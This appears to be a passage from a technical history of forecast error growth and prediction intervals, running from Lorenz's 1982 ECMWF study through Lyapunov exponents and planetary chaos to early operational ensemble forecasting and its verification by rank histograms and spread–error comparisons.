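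Lorenz used 100 days of forecasts, from 1 December 1980 to 10 March 1981, of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. The smallest differences between forecasts, about 25 metres, took 3.5 days to double. Larger ones grew more slowly, and all seemed to approach a limit of about 110 metres. Under the quadratic law he had used for pairs of similar weather states in 1969, this implied a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. He then adjusted the forecasts so that each component of the height map had the right mean and variance, which shortened the doubling time to 2.16 days. For the Northern Hemisphere alone, where it was winter, he got 1.85 days.

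Lorenz also compared the forecasts with the analyses. The differences between them reflect the model's faults as well as the growth of starting errors, and they grew about twice as much per day as equally large differences between forecasts. He treated the excess growth as room for improvement. Using the adjusted Northern Hemisphere figures, he estimated that ten-day forecasts could eventually become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, even if one-day forecasts got no better. Halving the one-day error would add another two days.

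He called this the optimistic view. The pessimistic view was that errors would grow faster in more realistic models, removing some of the expected gain. This view was partly right at first. Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001), in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, report that between 1981 and 1994 ECMWF's forecasts for a few days ahead improved considerably, but errors also grew faster in the model, and longer forecasts improved less than expected. Over the 1990s, though, its Northern Hemisphere forecasts gained about a day of lead time. Bengtsson and Hodges (2006), in *A note on atmospheric predictability*, repeated Lorenz's method with the smaller errors of six-hour forecasts and found room for a further gain of more than three days.

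Lorenz noted in the 1982 paper that, at six days, a map of average weather with faint random variation added would have had a smaller root-mean-square error than the ECMWF forecast. This follows from the two saturation levels. He considered it a flaw in the score, since no serious modeller would replace a forecast with a map that contained no moving weather systems. But a single map can't both look like real weather and have the smallest possible error. An ensemble provides both, because each run looks like real weather and the average of the runs has the small error.

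### The growth curve

Lorenz's quadratic law becomes easier to read when written with the saturation level, E∞:

dE/dt = aE(1 − E/E∞)

Here a is still the growth rate of small errors, and the solution is the S-shaped logistic curve:

E/E∞ = 1/[1 + (E∞/E₀ − 1)e^(−at)]

For example, if a = 0.35 per day, small errors double in about two days. A starting error E₀ of 5% of saturation then grows to about 10% at day 2, 23% at day 5, 64% at day 10 and 91% at day 15. Pure exponential growth gives nearly the same figure at day 2, but an impossible 166% at day 10.

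We can turn this curve into intervals if we assume that errors saturate at 110 metres, as in Lorenz's data, so that s is 110/√2, or 78 metres. We also assume that every place has the same variability, that errors are Gaussian (normally distributed), and that the single run is a random member of a large, perfect ensemble. The run's error is then √2σ at every lead time, so σ is the same percentage of s as the error is of saturation. Since 90% of a Gaussian distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, we get the following 90% intervals.

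| Day | Error of single run, share of saturation | Error of single run | 90% interval around ensemble mean | 90% interval around single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6 m | ±6 m | ±9 m |
| 2 | 10% | 11 m | ±12 m | ±17 m |
| 5 | 23% | 26 m | ±30 m | ±42 m |
| 10 | 64% | 70 m | ±81 m | ±115 m |
| 15 | 91% | 100 m | ±116 m | ±165 m |
| Limit | 100% | 110 m | ±128 m | ±181 m |

Both sets of intervals cover 90% of outcomes, but those around the ensemble mean are narrower. Combining the width of one set with the centre of the other spoils the calibration. At saturation, an interval of ±128 metres around a single run covers only about 76% of outcomes, and one of ±181 metres around the climatological mean covers 98%.

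In practice, a centre starts its main forecast from its best estimate, near the middle of the cloud, rather than from a random point. The error of that forecast is close to σ at first and rises to √2σ only as the forecast stops depending on the starting state. If the 5% starting error is that of the best estimate, both intervals begin at ±9 metres.

Errors in ECMWF's forecasts do level off in roughly this way. Simmons and Hollingsworth examined 21-day forecasts and subtracted the average bias. Near the end of the three weeks, Northern Hemisphere errors flattened close to the level set by the atmosphere's natural variance.

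### Adding the model's own errors

In the logistic law, a forecast that starts perfectly stays perfect, which isn't true of any real model. Leith had added a constant source of error to a growth equation in 1978, but his equation had no saturation. Kalnay and Dalcher (1985) fitted a law that included both, and Dalcher and Kalnay published the extended version in 1987. In the form now in use it is

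dE/dt = (aE + S)(1 − E/E∞)

S is the rate at which the model would create error from a perfect start. Suppose it is 2% of saturation per day in the example above. At the start, the model then adds slightly more error than chaos does, which contributes 0.35 × 5% = 1.75% per day. The error reaches 38% of saturation at day 5 instead of 23%, and 81% at day 10 instead of 64%. It passes 64% after 7.6 days, more than two days earlier than it would without the model's faults. The intervals therefore need to widen faster, but an ensemble run entirely on the faulty model can miss this extra error, which later led to a long dispute over what ensemble probabilities mean.

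Dalcher and Kalnay applied their law to Lorenz's data. Buizza (2010), in *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error*, reports that they found a growth rate of 0.43 per day in the northern winter, with the error reaching half its saturation value after 5.5 days and 95% after 12. He compares this rate directly with Lorenz's doubling time of 1.85 days. But according to Žagar, Horvat and colleagues (2017), in *Scale-dependent estimates of the growth of forecast uncertainties in a global prediction system*, Dalcher and Kalnay fitted the variance of the error, whereas Lorenz used its square root, the root-mean-square error. For small errors, the variance has twice the growth rate of the root-mean-square error. If Žagar and colleagues are right, a rate of 0.43 per day would mean that the root-mean-square error doubles in 3.2 days rather than 1.6. After 5.5 days it would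 have reached 71% of its saturation value, the level at which a single run becomes no better than the climatological mean.

The shape of the curve also depends on whether the logistic law is applied to the error variance or to the root-mean-square error. With the same starting error and early growth as in the example, a logistic law for the variance puts the root-mean-square error at 86% of saturation on day 10 instead of 64%. Lorenz warned in 1982 that other curves would fit his data about as well as the quadratic law.

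### Later fits, and what the law leaves out

Researchers have been fitting these curves to ECMWF forecasts ever since, and Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, uses the method to discuss learned forecasting models. Bednář, Raidl and Mikšovský, in *Recalculation of error growth models' parameters for the ECMWF forecast system*, estimated the growth rate using forecasts from 1986 to 2011. They first tested the fitting method on a simple chaotic system designed by Lorenz, where they could calculate that small errors grow at 0.35 per day. The fits gave rates from 0.19 to 0.48 per day, depending on the growth law and how they averaged the errors.

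The same laws gave growth rates of 0.21 to 0.50 per day for the ECMWF forecasts. Bednář and colleagues corrected each fit by its error in the simple system, where the true value was known, and got 0.32 to 0.41 per day, or doubling times of 1.7 to 2.2 days. This narrower range is less secure than it looks, because the correction assumes that the fits are off by the same amount in both systems. They had tuned the simple system so that its error curves resembled ECMWF's, but nobody can check that assumption directly.

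Their fitted saturation levels also varied, from 106 to 138 metres for the gaps between successive forecasts. Ten-day forecasts end before the error saturates, so these levels are extrapolations. Forecasters who need the final width of an interval would do better to measure s from past weather than to use a fitted curve.

The model-error term, S, is the hardest part to interpret. Its standard meaning, still given in *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025), is the contribution of model errors. Yet when Bednář and colleagues fitted the law to differences between forecasts from the same model, where S should be zero, they got 1 to 2 metres per day, compared with 2 to 3 for the actual forecast errors. Simmons and Hollingsworth argued that S also includes the effect of analysis errors that grow unusually fast in the first day or two.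 *Interpreting Forecast Error Growth and Saturation Curves* (2015) warns that dividing the error between the starting state and the model can be ambiguous and lead to wrong conclusions.

A single curve also combines errors from weather systems of very different sizes. In ECMWF ensemble forecasts from May 2015, Žagar and colleagues found that errors at scales under 1,000 km seemed to saturate after two days, while the largest scales kept useful skill for about seven. The total can look regular despite such differences. In *When is logistic error growth a spectral reduction?*, Peña (2026) constructs a two-scale example in which the total error energy follows the logistic law exactly. When the total is at half its saturation value, one scale is at 70% and the other at 30%. An interval based on the total would be too narrow for the first scale and too wide for the second.

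The curve of error against lead time is an average over many forecasts, so intervals taken from it at a given lead time have the same width whatever the weather pattern at the start. Over a whole winter, such intervals could cover 90% of outcomes, but nearly all of them in settled spells and far too few when the weather was about to change.

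## 1968 to 2002: Lyapunov exponents and why an average growth rate does not set an interval

In 1968 the Soviet mathematician Valery Oseledets proved that small errors have well-defined long-run growth rates in a very wide class of systems. The largest of these rates, the Lyapunov exponent, became the standard measure of chaos, and many authors used its inverse as the time scale of prediction. But an interval has to fit the error of a particular forecast at a particular lead time, and Oseledets's theorem only describes average growth over the long run.

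### What Oseledets proved

Take a system of d variables that follows dx/dt = F(x). While an error z is small enough, it obeys a linear equation:

dz/dt = J(x(t)) z

J is the Jacobian, a d × d table of how strongly each variable's rate of change responds to a small change in each variable. It changes as the system moves, so errors grow faster in some places than in others. As Boffetta and colleagues summarise the theorem, almost every starting state has d perpendicular directions e₁, e₂, … such that, after a long time,

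z(t) ≈ c₁e₁e^(λ₁t) + c₂e₂e^(λ₂t) + … + c_d e_d e^(λ_d t)

The constants c depend on the starting error. The rates λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the Lyapunov exponents, one for each variable, and "the Lyapunov exponent" means the largest, λ₁. A tiny ball of possible states becomes an ellipsoid, and the λ₁ term eventually dominates for nearly every starting error. If the system is ergodic, meaning that almost every long run spends the same share of its time in any given region, the exponents are the same for almost every starting state.

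Lorenz's 1963 equations have Lyapunov exponents of about 0.91, 0 and −14.6. The zero exponent applies to errors along the trajectory, which only shift the timing. The exponents add up to −(σ + 1 + b), or about −13.7, because the equations shrink any small volume of states at that rate. A small ball of states therefore stretches in one direction and thins much faster in another.

For all but a few simple maps, people have to estimate the exponents by computer. Vannitsem (2017), in *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions*, describes the usual method. A program follows a long run of the system along with a set of perpendicular vectors that obey the linear equation. Without correction, the vectors would all turn toward the fastest-growing direction, so at regular intervals the program records how much each has stretched, makes them perpendicular again and resets their lengths to one.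 For each vector, the average logarithm of its stretches, divided by the time between resets, gives one exponent. For a model of the winter atmosphere with 1,449 variables, Vannitsem reports 102 positive exponents. The largest is 0.23 per day, so small errors double about every three days.

Multiplying the width of the starting interval by e^(0.23t) can give the wrong interval, because even the average error may not grow at that rate unless several conditions hold. Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich (1999) list them in *Uncertainty dynamics and predictability in chaotic systems*. The model must be perfect. The errors must be infinitesimal and already point in the fastest-growing direction. The forecaster must average the logarithms of the errors, not the errors themselves, over enough starts to cover the attractor, the set of states in which the system settles. They also point out that an infinitesimal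 error can't limit a forecast. By the time an error is large enough to matter, the linear equation is no longer exact.

The condition about direction matters even without chaos. Smith and colleagues give a linear example in which every error eventually dies away, at a rate of 0.5 in one direction and 2.5 in another. If those directions are nearly parallel, a small error can consist of two large components that almost cancel. Because one component decays much faster than the other, they stop cancelling, and the error grows for a while before it shrinks.

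### Places where every small error shrinks

Growth also depends on where the system is, and in Lorenz's equations it can be negative for every possible error at once. Write u, v and w for small errors in X, Y and Z. The linear equation gives

½ d(u² + v² + w²)/dt = −σu² − v² − bw² + (σ + r − Z)uv + Yuw

The first three terms on the right always shrink the error, and only the last two can make it grow. Both are weak when Z is near σ + r and Y is near zero. Smith and colleagues proved that the total is negative, whatever the direction of the error, wherever

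(Z − σ − r)²/(4σ) + Y²/(4bσ) < 1

With the standard parameter values, all small errors shrink while the system is inside an elliptical tube around Y = 0, Z = 38, which extends 6.3 units either way in Z and 10.3 in Y. The system spends 13.4% of its time there, although the Lyapunov exponent is positive.

A calibrated interval should therefore sometimes get narrower as the lead time grows. In one of Smith's examples, 512 equally plausible starting states spread out at first and then draw together as they enter such a region, so a forecast for time 0.4 is expected to be more accurate than one for time 0.2. Later the states divide between the two wings of the attractor, and their standard deviation exceeds that of climatology, although the forecast still contains considerable information. Two short intervals, one for each wing, would then do better than a single interval around the mean.

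Lorenz's system may be unusual in having regions where all small errors shrink. Smith and colleagues also proved that two other well-known chaotic systems, the Rössler and Moore–Spiegel equations, have no such regions. They said nobody knew whether the return of forecast skill as errors shrink mattered for the atmosphere.

However, the largest exponent is a poor predictor of doubling times in all three systems. Smith and colleagues started tens of thousands of tiny errors across each attractor, in the direction associated with that exponent, and measured how long each took to double.

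| System | Doubling time implied by exponent | Mean doubling time | Median doubling time | Mean quadrupling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 1963 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.32 |
| Moore–Spiegel | 4.17 | 1.22 | 0.24 | 2.18 |
| Rössler | 7.75 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 8.33 |

In the Moore–Spiegel system, half the errors double within about a seventeenth of the time calculated from the Lyapunov exponent. The mean quadrupling time is less than twice the mean doubling time in every row of the table, because errors grow in bursts and one that has just doubled is often about to double again. Smith notes that one can build chaotic systems with an exponent above one doubling per step and an arbitrarily long average doubling time. This is possible because the exponent is an average rate, and the inverse of an average rate can be far from the average time.

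### Rates for a particular start

The obvious remedy is to measure growth from a given state over a given time. This is the finite-time (or local) Lyapunov exponent:

λ_t(x₀) = (1/t) ln(|z(t)|/|z(0)|)

The finite-time exponent λ_t, like λ, measures the growth rate of an infinitesimal error, but over the forecast's lead time t. Lorenz used such rates in 1965 to show how much predictability varied in his 28-variable model. If the error stays small, replacing λ with λ_t in the usual formula gives a separate predicted horizon for each starting state.

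How much these rates vary depends on the model. In a 12-variable model of the atmosphere, Vannitsem measured growth over steps of about eight minutes and found rates from −1 to 1 per day, with a standard deviation twice the exponent. In the 1,449-variable model, the rates varied much less and were nearly always positive. Vannitsem notes that the quality of real forecasts varies from day to day, possibly because of rain, convection and other processes that the larger model leaves out. The larger model's steadier rates are therefore weak evidence that one interval width would serve for every starting state.

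Over long times, the finite-time exponents from different starting points all converge on λ. This convergence doesn't justify using one interval width everywhere, because a small difference in rate multiplied by a long time makes a large difference in the error.

### A factor of four or a factor of one

In Smith's example, an error either grows by a factor of four or stays the same at each step, with equal chance. The average logarithm of the growth factor is (ln 4 + ln 1)/2 = ln 2, so the exponent is the same as for an error that doubles at every step. After ten steps, the typical error has grown in five of them and is 4⁵ = 1,024 times its starting size.

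The mean error is much larger. The average factor per step is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so the mean error grows by a factor of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, over ten steps. The average squared factor is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, so the root-mean-square error, the usual score for weather forecasts, grows by a factor of √(8.5¹⁰), or about 44,000. A few starts account for most of both averages. The 5.5% with eight or more growing steps supply 68% of the mean error, and the 1.1% with nine or ten supply 89% of the mean squared error.

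In a chaotic system, error growth depends on the starting state. If starting errors are Gaussian and errors stay far below saturation, the correct 90% interval extends to either side of the forecast by 1.645 times the starting standard deviation times the growth from that particular start. The table shows the result when a forecaster instead uses the same growth factor, and so the same interval width, for every start.

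| Growth factor used for every start | Coverage, all starts | Coverage, five growing steps or fewer (62% of starts) | Coverage, seven or more (17% of starts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (typical, from the exponent) | 67% | 96% | 6% |
| 7,600 (chosen to give 90% overall) | 90% | 100% | 42% |
| 9,500 (mean) | 91% | 100% | 50% |
| 44,000 (root-mean-square) | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Intervals based on the exponent are far too narrow overall, while those based on the root-mean-square error are too wide. A Gaussian with that root-mean-square error as its standard deviation does not fit a mixture of mostly small errors and a few enormous ones. A forecaster with a long record could find by trial and error the factor of about 7,600 that gives 90% coverage. But those intervals would be more than seven times too wide for a typical start and would miss most outcomes when errors grow fastest.

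The mismatch gets worse with lead time. Boffetta and colleagues describe it with generalised exponents, which track the average of any power q of the growth factor R:

L(q) = lim (t→∞) (1/t) ln⟨R(t)^q⟩

If errors grow at the same rate from every start, L(q) is λq. Otherwise, approximating ln R by a Gaussian with mean λt and variance μt gives L(q) = λq + μq²/2. The mean error then grows at the rate λ + μ/2 and the root-mean-square error at λ + μ. The standard deviation of the finite-time exponent is √(μ/t), which shrinks with time, but that of ln R is √(μt), which grows. In the example where errors grow by a factor of four or one at each step, μ is 0.48 per step. A start whose ln R is one standard deviation above the mean therefore has an error about 9 times the typical size after ten steps and about 80 times after forty.

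The Gaussian approximation is good near the middle of the distribution and poor at the extremes. For ten steps of the same example, it gives a mean growth of 11,300, which is tolerable, but a root-mean-square growth of 125,000, which is almost three times the true value. It allows a few errors to grow by more than a factor of four at every step, which can't happen.

Boffetta and colleagues measured how much this affects the horizon in Lorenz's equations. With the standard heating, r = 28, μ is only 0.06 and the usual horizon formula works acceptably. The horizons cluster around 10.8 time units, with a standard deviation of 1.8. With r raised to 166.3, μ is 3.9 and the formula is misleading. The mean horizon falls to 8.2, the standard deviation rises to 4.4, and a long tail of forecasts stays good for much longer.

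Researchers often choose to average logarithms. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) does so in its simulations because the fastest-growing runs dominate the ordinary mean. This is a sensible way to describe a typical run, but intervals also have to cover the outcomes of atypical runs.

### Fast motions that dominate the exponent

The atmosphere's largest Lyapunov exponent is set by the errors that grow fastest, which are in gusts rather than depressions. Scaling estimates for turbulence by Valadão and colleagues imply a Lyapunov time of about three thousandths of a second for a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across. That figure applies only while errors in the wind stay below about 6 centimetres per second. Errors in forecasts of tomorrow's weather are larger than that, and the doubling of such small errors doesn't matter to forecasters.

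Adding small-scale detail to a weather model raises its Lyapunov exponent, which, taken literally, would mean that the detail makes the model worse. Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues, in *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, resolve this paradox with two coupled copies of Lorenz's 1963 system, one running about ten times as fast as the other. Uncoupled, the fast copy has an exponent of 12.17 and the slow copy has one of 0.905. When they are weakly coupled, the combined system has an exponent of 11.5. A tiny error in the slow part at first grows at this fast rate. Once the error in the fast part saturates, the slow part's error grows at close to its own rate of 0.9.

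To describe both stages, they use the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, in *Predictability in the large*, had introduced for turbulence. The researcher runs the full equations from two nearby states, records the time τ(δ) that their separation takes to grow from δ to rδ, where r is a modest factor such as 2, and averages over many runs:

λ(δ) = ln r/⟨τ(δ)⟩

For very small δ this equals the ordinary exponent. For larger errors it gives the growth rate at the size the forecaster actually has, and the horizon becomes a sum over sizes:

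T = ∫ dδ/(δ λ(δ)), from the starting error δ₀ to the tolerance Δ

In the coupled system, the error growth rate drops when the slow part's error passes about 0.01. If we treat the drop as sudden, from 11.5 to 0.9, an error of one millionth takes 0.8 time units to reach 0.01 and another 5.1 to reach 1. The ordinary formula, which uses 11.5 throughout, gives a total of 1.2 units instead of 5.9. An interval for the slow variable that widened at the exponent's rate would be far too wide for most of that time.

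Aurell and colleagues found that in three-dimensional turbulence λ(δ) is proportional to 1/δ² for errors between the smallest and largest eddies. The integral gives a horizon proportional to Δ² − δ₀². If the starting error is a tenth of the tolerance, the horizon is already 99% of its maximum, and better observations can add at most the remaining 1% unless they make the error too small for this law to apply. Lorenz argued for this finite limit in 1969, and here it follows from a growth rate that depends on the size of the error.

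*Time-Lagged Recurrence* (2024) criticises finite-size exponents for assuming that errors grow exponentially, which large errors often don't. The criticism seems too strong, because the exponential form of the definition doesn't require exponential growth. For example, a rate proportional to 1/δ² makes the error grow as the square root of time. A more serious limitation for intervals is that λ(δ) is an average over starting states, so it again gives the same interval width for every start. Its value can also depend on how the researcher measures the distance between two states.

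### Large errors from a particular start

In the 2000s Jianping Li, Ruiqiang Ding and others combined the two remedies. Their nonlinear local Lyapunov exponent keeps both the particular start and the finite error:

λ(x₀, δ₀, τ) = (1/τ) ln(|δ(τ)|/|δ₀|)

The nonlinear local Lyapunov exponent has the same form as the finite-time exponent, but δ(τ) is the actual separation between two runs of the full equations. Averaging the exponent over many starting errors around the same state and multiplying by τ gives the average log growth, which levels off when the errors saturate. In *Relationships between the Limit of Predictability and Initial Error*, Ding and Li (2013) define the horizon as the time at which this growth reaches 95% of its saturation level.

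Huai, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying local predictability of the Lorenz system*, applied the method to 50,000 states on the Lorenz attractor, with 10,000 starting errors of size 0.0001 around each. The horizons ranged from about 6 to 18 time units. They were mostly longer near the inner and outer edges of each wing, where the system tends to keep circling before it switches to the other wing, and shorter in between. Finite-time exponents gave a different pattern. An earlier study had found fast early growth on one part of a slice through the attractor and shrinking errors on another, but Huai and colleagues found average horizons of 11.7 and 11.4 on the same two parts, so rapid early growth is evidently a poor guide to when a forecast will become useless.

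Neighbouring states sometimes had very different predictability horizons. Ding, Li and Ha (2008), in *Nonlinear Local Lyapunov Exponent and Quantification of Local Predictability*, also found this on the Hénon attractor, another standard example of chaos. So a forecaster can't safely base the width of an interval on the errors from one similar past case.

The ordinary exponent is still useful for estimating how much a smaller initial error extends the forecast horizon. Li and Ding (2011), in *Relationship between the predictability limit and initial error in chaotic systems*, found that the logarithmic relation in the usual horizon formula still holds in the logistic map and the Lorenz system when errors saturate, because the time from the end of exponential growth to saturation is about the same whatever the initial error. In the Lorenz system, with an exponent of 0.91, instruments ten times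 as precise should therefore extend the horizon by about 2.5 time units. The relation fails when fast and slow parts interact. Ding and Li found that a fixed error in the fast part of a coupled Lorenz system limits the slow part's horizon, however precisely one measures the slow part.

None of these exponents gives an interval. The nonlinear local exponent comes closest, but someone who has made 10,000 runs from around one state can read the 5th and 95th percentiles directly from the results. Averaging the logarithms of those results first only discards information needed to set an interval.

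### The solar system

The Lyapunov exponent is least informative about forecast intervals when the variable of interest is only weakly coupled to the chaotic part of the system. Boffetta and colleagues give the example of two planets and a small asteroid on a chaotic orbit. The planets move regularly if the asteroid has no mass. Any mass at all makes the three bodies a single chaotic system with a positive exponent, but a tiny asteroid can hardly make the planets unpredictable.

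They illustrate this with a point that rotates regularly and receives a push of relative strength ε = 0.00001 from a chaotic map at each step. The error in the chaotic part soon saturates and then acts on the rotating point like random noise, so the point's error grows as ε√t. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred million steps, whereas the horizon formula, with the system's exponent of ln 2 and a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰, gives 30 steps. The square-root rule for widening intervals, which failed badly in the doubling map, is correct for this variable.

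The real planets behave somewhat similarly. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) reports that the inner planets have a Lyapunov time of five million years, yet their simulated orbits remain remarkably stable over billions of years, or hundreds of Lyapunov times. With that Lyapunov time, a relative error of one part in a million would reach 10% after about 58 million years. By 1990, Jacques Laskar had concluded that nobody would ever be able to calculate the planets' exact orbits more than a few tens of millions of years into the past or future.

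In *Chaotic diffusion in the Solar System* (2008), Laskar instead used 1,001 simulated orbits to give probability distributions for every planet's eccentricity (how far its orbit departs from a circle) and inclination (how far it tilts). Nobody can predict where the Earth will be on its orbit in a billion years, but these distributions still give a range for the orbit's shape. They leave out the first 250 million years because the simulated orbits hadn't yet mixed properly.

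*Chaotic diffusion of the fundamental frequencies in the Solar System* (2021) examines how the distributions of the slow frequencies at which the orbits turn and tilt change over time. The simulated solutions first separate exponentially. That growth then saturates, and the solutions spread much more slowly, which the study describes with time-dependent distributions beyond 60 million years. The solutions can take several hundred million years to lose all trace of their common starting state. An interval based on the five-million-year Lyapunov time would have reached its full width long before then.

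Mogavero and colleagues explain the gap by computing all the exponents, not just the largest. The exponents of the inner planets span two orders of magnitude, and the smallest correspond to timescales of hundreds of millions of years. These small exponents belong to combinations of orbital variables that stay almost constant, because only weak resonances (repeated small tugs in step with each other) can change them. These combinations appear to keep the orbits within bounds while the faster chaos makes their details unpredictable.

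Astronomers can't check these billion-year ranges the way meteorologists check forecasts, by issuing thousands and counting how many outcomes fall inside the predicted range. The 1,001 orbits show how far the model's solutions spread, so the stated probabilities depend on the model being right.

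## 1992 to 2005: operational ensembles and the first tests of their spread

In December 1992, two weather centres, ECMWF and the US National Meteorological Center (later the National Centers for Environmental Prediction, or NCEP), began including ensembles in their routine forecasts. Unlike the average error curve, an ensemble gives each forecast its own width, and the centres could soon check those widths against thousands of outcomes.

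ECMWF began with 33 runs per forecast. NCEP, the American centre, began with 14 a day, including some started on the previous two days. *Ensemble forecasting at NCEP and the breeding method* (Toth and Kalnay, 1997) reports that by March 1994 NCEP had 17 independent forecasts a day, running up to 16 days ahead.

### Choosing the starting errors

Neither centre followed Leith's proposal to draw the starting states at random. *Ensemble forecasting at NMC and the breeding method* (Toth and Kalnay, 1995) explains the American centre's reasons. Each analysis combines new observations with a short forecast from the previous analysis. The observations add random errors, most of which shrink or barely grow for a day or two. The short forecast carries over errors that have already been growing, and there are too few observations to remove them. These growing errors take far fewer forms than random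 ones, so a small ensemble has some chance of sampling them.

Toth and Kalnay use Lorenz's logistic law to show why the form of the perturbations matters. In the earlier example, with a growth rate of 0.35 per day, an error that starts at 5% of saturation reaches 64% after ten days. Two more runs, with starts shifted by 4% of saturation in either direction along the actual error, begin with errors of 9% and 1% and reach 77% and 25%. The average of these two runs has an error of only 51%, because the larger error has begun to saturate and the smaller one hasn't. But averaging adds error if the forecaster perturbs the start in a growing pattern that the analysis already had right.

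The American centre looked for the right patterns by "breeding" them:

1. Add a small arbitrary change to the analysis.
2. Run the model for a short time, such as a day, from both the altered and the unaltered state.
3. Subtract one forecast from the other.
4. Shrink the difference to the size of the original change.
5. Add it to the next day's analysis and return to step 2.

Growing patterns make up more of the difference after each round of breeding, and the rest fade. After three or four days the difference grows by a factor of about 1.6 per day, so it doubles in about a day and a half. The analysis cycle works in much the same way, with observations shrinking the errors, so bred patterns should resemble the errors that recent weather has left in the analysis.

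The size chosen in step 4 determines which patterns emerge. With changes between 1% and 10% of the atmosphere's natural variability, Toth and Kalnay got patterns on the scale of weather systems. Below 0.1%, the changes grew more than fivefold per day because convection dominated. Convective errors saturate long before they reach the size of real analysis errors, so they are of little use to forecasters.

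Toth and Kalnay ran twenty breeding cycles from different arbitrary perturbations and found much the same patterns over roughly half the globe. Elsewhere the cycles produced several different patterns, so the centre needed more than one cycle. It added each pattern to the analysis in one run and subtracted it in another. Unpaired patterns improved the ensemble mean less than two thirds as much as these pairs did. In later versions the centre also allowed larger perturbations over poorly observed regions such as the Pacific.

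ECMWF instead looked for errors that would grow fastest in the coming forecast. Over a day or two a small error z changes almost linearly, so a matrix L converts the error at the start into the error at time T:

z(T) = L z(0)

The leading singular vector is the starting error with the largest growth, |z(T)|/|z(0)|. The next one grows most among errors perpendicular to the first, and so on. They are the eigenvectors of LᵀL, where Lᵀ is the transpose of L. Since L is too large to write out, the program computes them with a linearised version of the weather model and its adjoint, which traces sensitivities backwards in time. ECMWF measured the size of an error by its total energy. It combined the leading vectors, scaled them to match estimates of the analysis error, and both added the results to the analysis and subtracted them from it.

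ECMWF's *IFS documentation Cy28r1 Part V* defends starting the ensemble from the fastest-growing errors partly on grounds of credibility. Runs may agree closely because the weather is predictable, or because the changes to their starting conditions missed the unstable directions in which the real error lay. In the second case, the forecast is confident but badly wrong. Using the fastest-growing errors should make such cases rarer.

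Toth and Kalnay objected that singular vectors depend on how one measures the size of an error, and that real analysis errors seldom look like them. Their objection matters for intervals because coverage depends on how likely each starting error is, as well as on how fast it would grow. In *Assessment of the status of global ensemble prediction*, Buizza, Houtekamer and colleagues compared the two centres' ensembles with Canada's for May to July 2002. Canada added random errors to the observations and made a separate analysis from each altered set. Over North America, the bred patterns could account for about 38% of the variance of forecast errors 12 to 24 hours ahead, and each of the other two methods for about 25%. ECMWF still had the best forecasts overall, which Buizza and colleagues mostly credit to its better model and analyses. By the second day, maps of the spread from all three centres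 looked much alike.

### Where the outcome falls among the members

In 1996 and 1997 Jeffrey Anderson, Thomas Hamill and Stephen Colucci, and Olivier Talagrand and colleagues proposed a simple way to check an ensemble. Sort its M members from lowest to highest. They divide the number line into M + 1 slots, of which M − 1 lie between neighbouring members and two lie beyond the ends. If the outcome behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to land in any slot, so the range from lowest to highest member should contain it with probability

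(M − 1)/(M + 1)

That is 82% for ten members, 90% for nineteen and about 96% for fifty. The formula holds for any shape of forecast distribution. It also holds at every lead time, because the range widens but the number of slots stays the same.

A rank histogram counts how often the outcome falls in each slot over many forecasts. A calibrated ensemble should produce a flat histogram, apart from chance variation. If the members lie too close together, too many outcomes land in the end slots and the histogram is U-shaped. Members that lie too far apart produce a dome, and a constant bias produces a slope. Suppose forecast errors are Gaussian and the ensemble has fifty members, centred correctly. If its spread is 20% too small, the range of its members contains about 91% of outcomes instead of 96%. With half the correct spread, it contains only about 73%.

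The histogram pools forecasts made in different conditions, so opposite errors can cancel. Hamill demonstrated this in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) by mixing three situations, two with forecasts biased in opposite directions and one with forecasts that are too wide. For example, suppose outcomes always come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A third of the forecasts have a mean of 0.5 and another third a mean of −0.5, both with the correct standard deviation. The rest have the correct mean but a standard deviation of 1.3. The 90% intervals cover 86%, 86% and 97% of outcomes in the three situations, or 89% on average, and the 50% intervals cover 51% on average. The histogram is almost flat even though every forecast has the wrong mean or standard deviation.

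Hamill also warned that a U-shaped histogram can come from biases that vary with the situation, even if the spread is adequate, and that observation errors distort the histogram. Forecast errors tend to be similar at neighbouring places and on successive days, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

### Comparing spread with error

The other common test compares the ensemble's spread with the error of its mean. For a calibrated ensemble of M members, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean should equal the average ensemble variance times Leith's factor of 1 + 1/M. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) credits Fortin and colleagues (2014) with proving that this holds whenever the outcome is exchangeable with the members, meaning that swapping it with any of them would leave the statistics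 unchanged. The root-mean-square error should therefore be about 5% larger than the spread with ten members and about 1% larger with fifty.

Forecasters have to average the variances before taking the square root. If the spread is 1 on half the days and 3 on the others, the root-mean-square spread is 2.24. Averaging the two spreads directly gives 2, which makes a good ensemble look 11% too narrow. A constant bias also makes the ensemble look too narrow because it adds to the error but not to the spread, so forecasters need to remove it first.

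An ensemble with the same spread every day can pass this test, although it then gives no more information than the average error curve did. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that even a perfect ensemble need not have a high correlation between each day's spread and that day's error. The spread describes the whole distribution of possible errors, and only one of those errors happens. For a perfect and very large ensemble with Gaussian errors, the correlation is only 0.36 if the spread typically varies by 30% around its average, and it can never exceed 0.80. Whitaker and Loughe conclude that the spread predicts the error best when it is unusually large or small.

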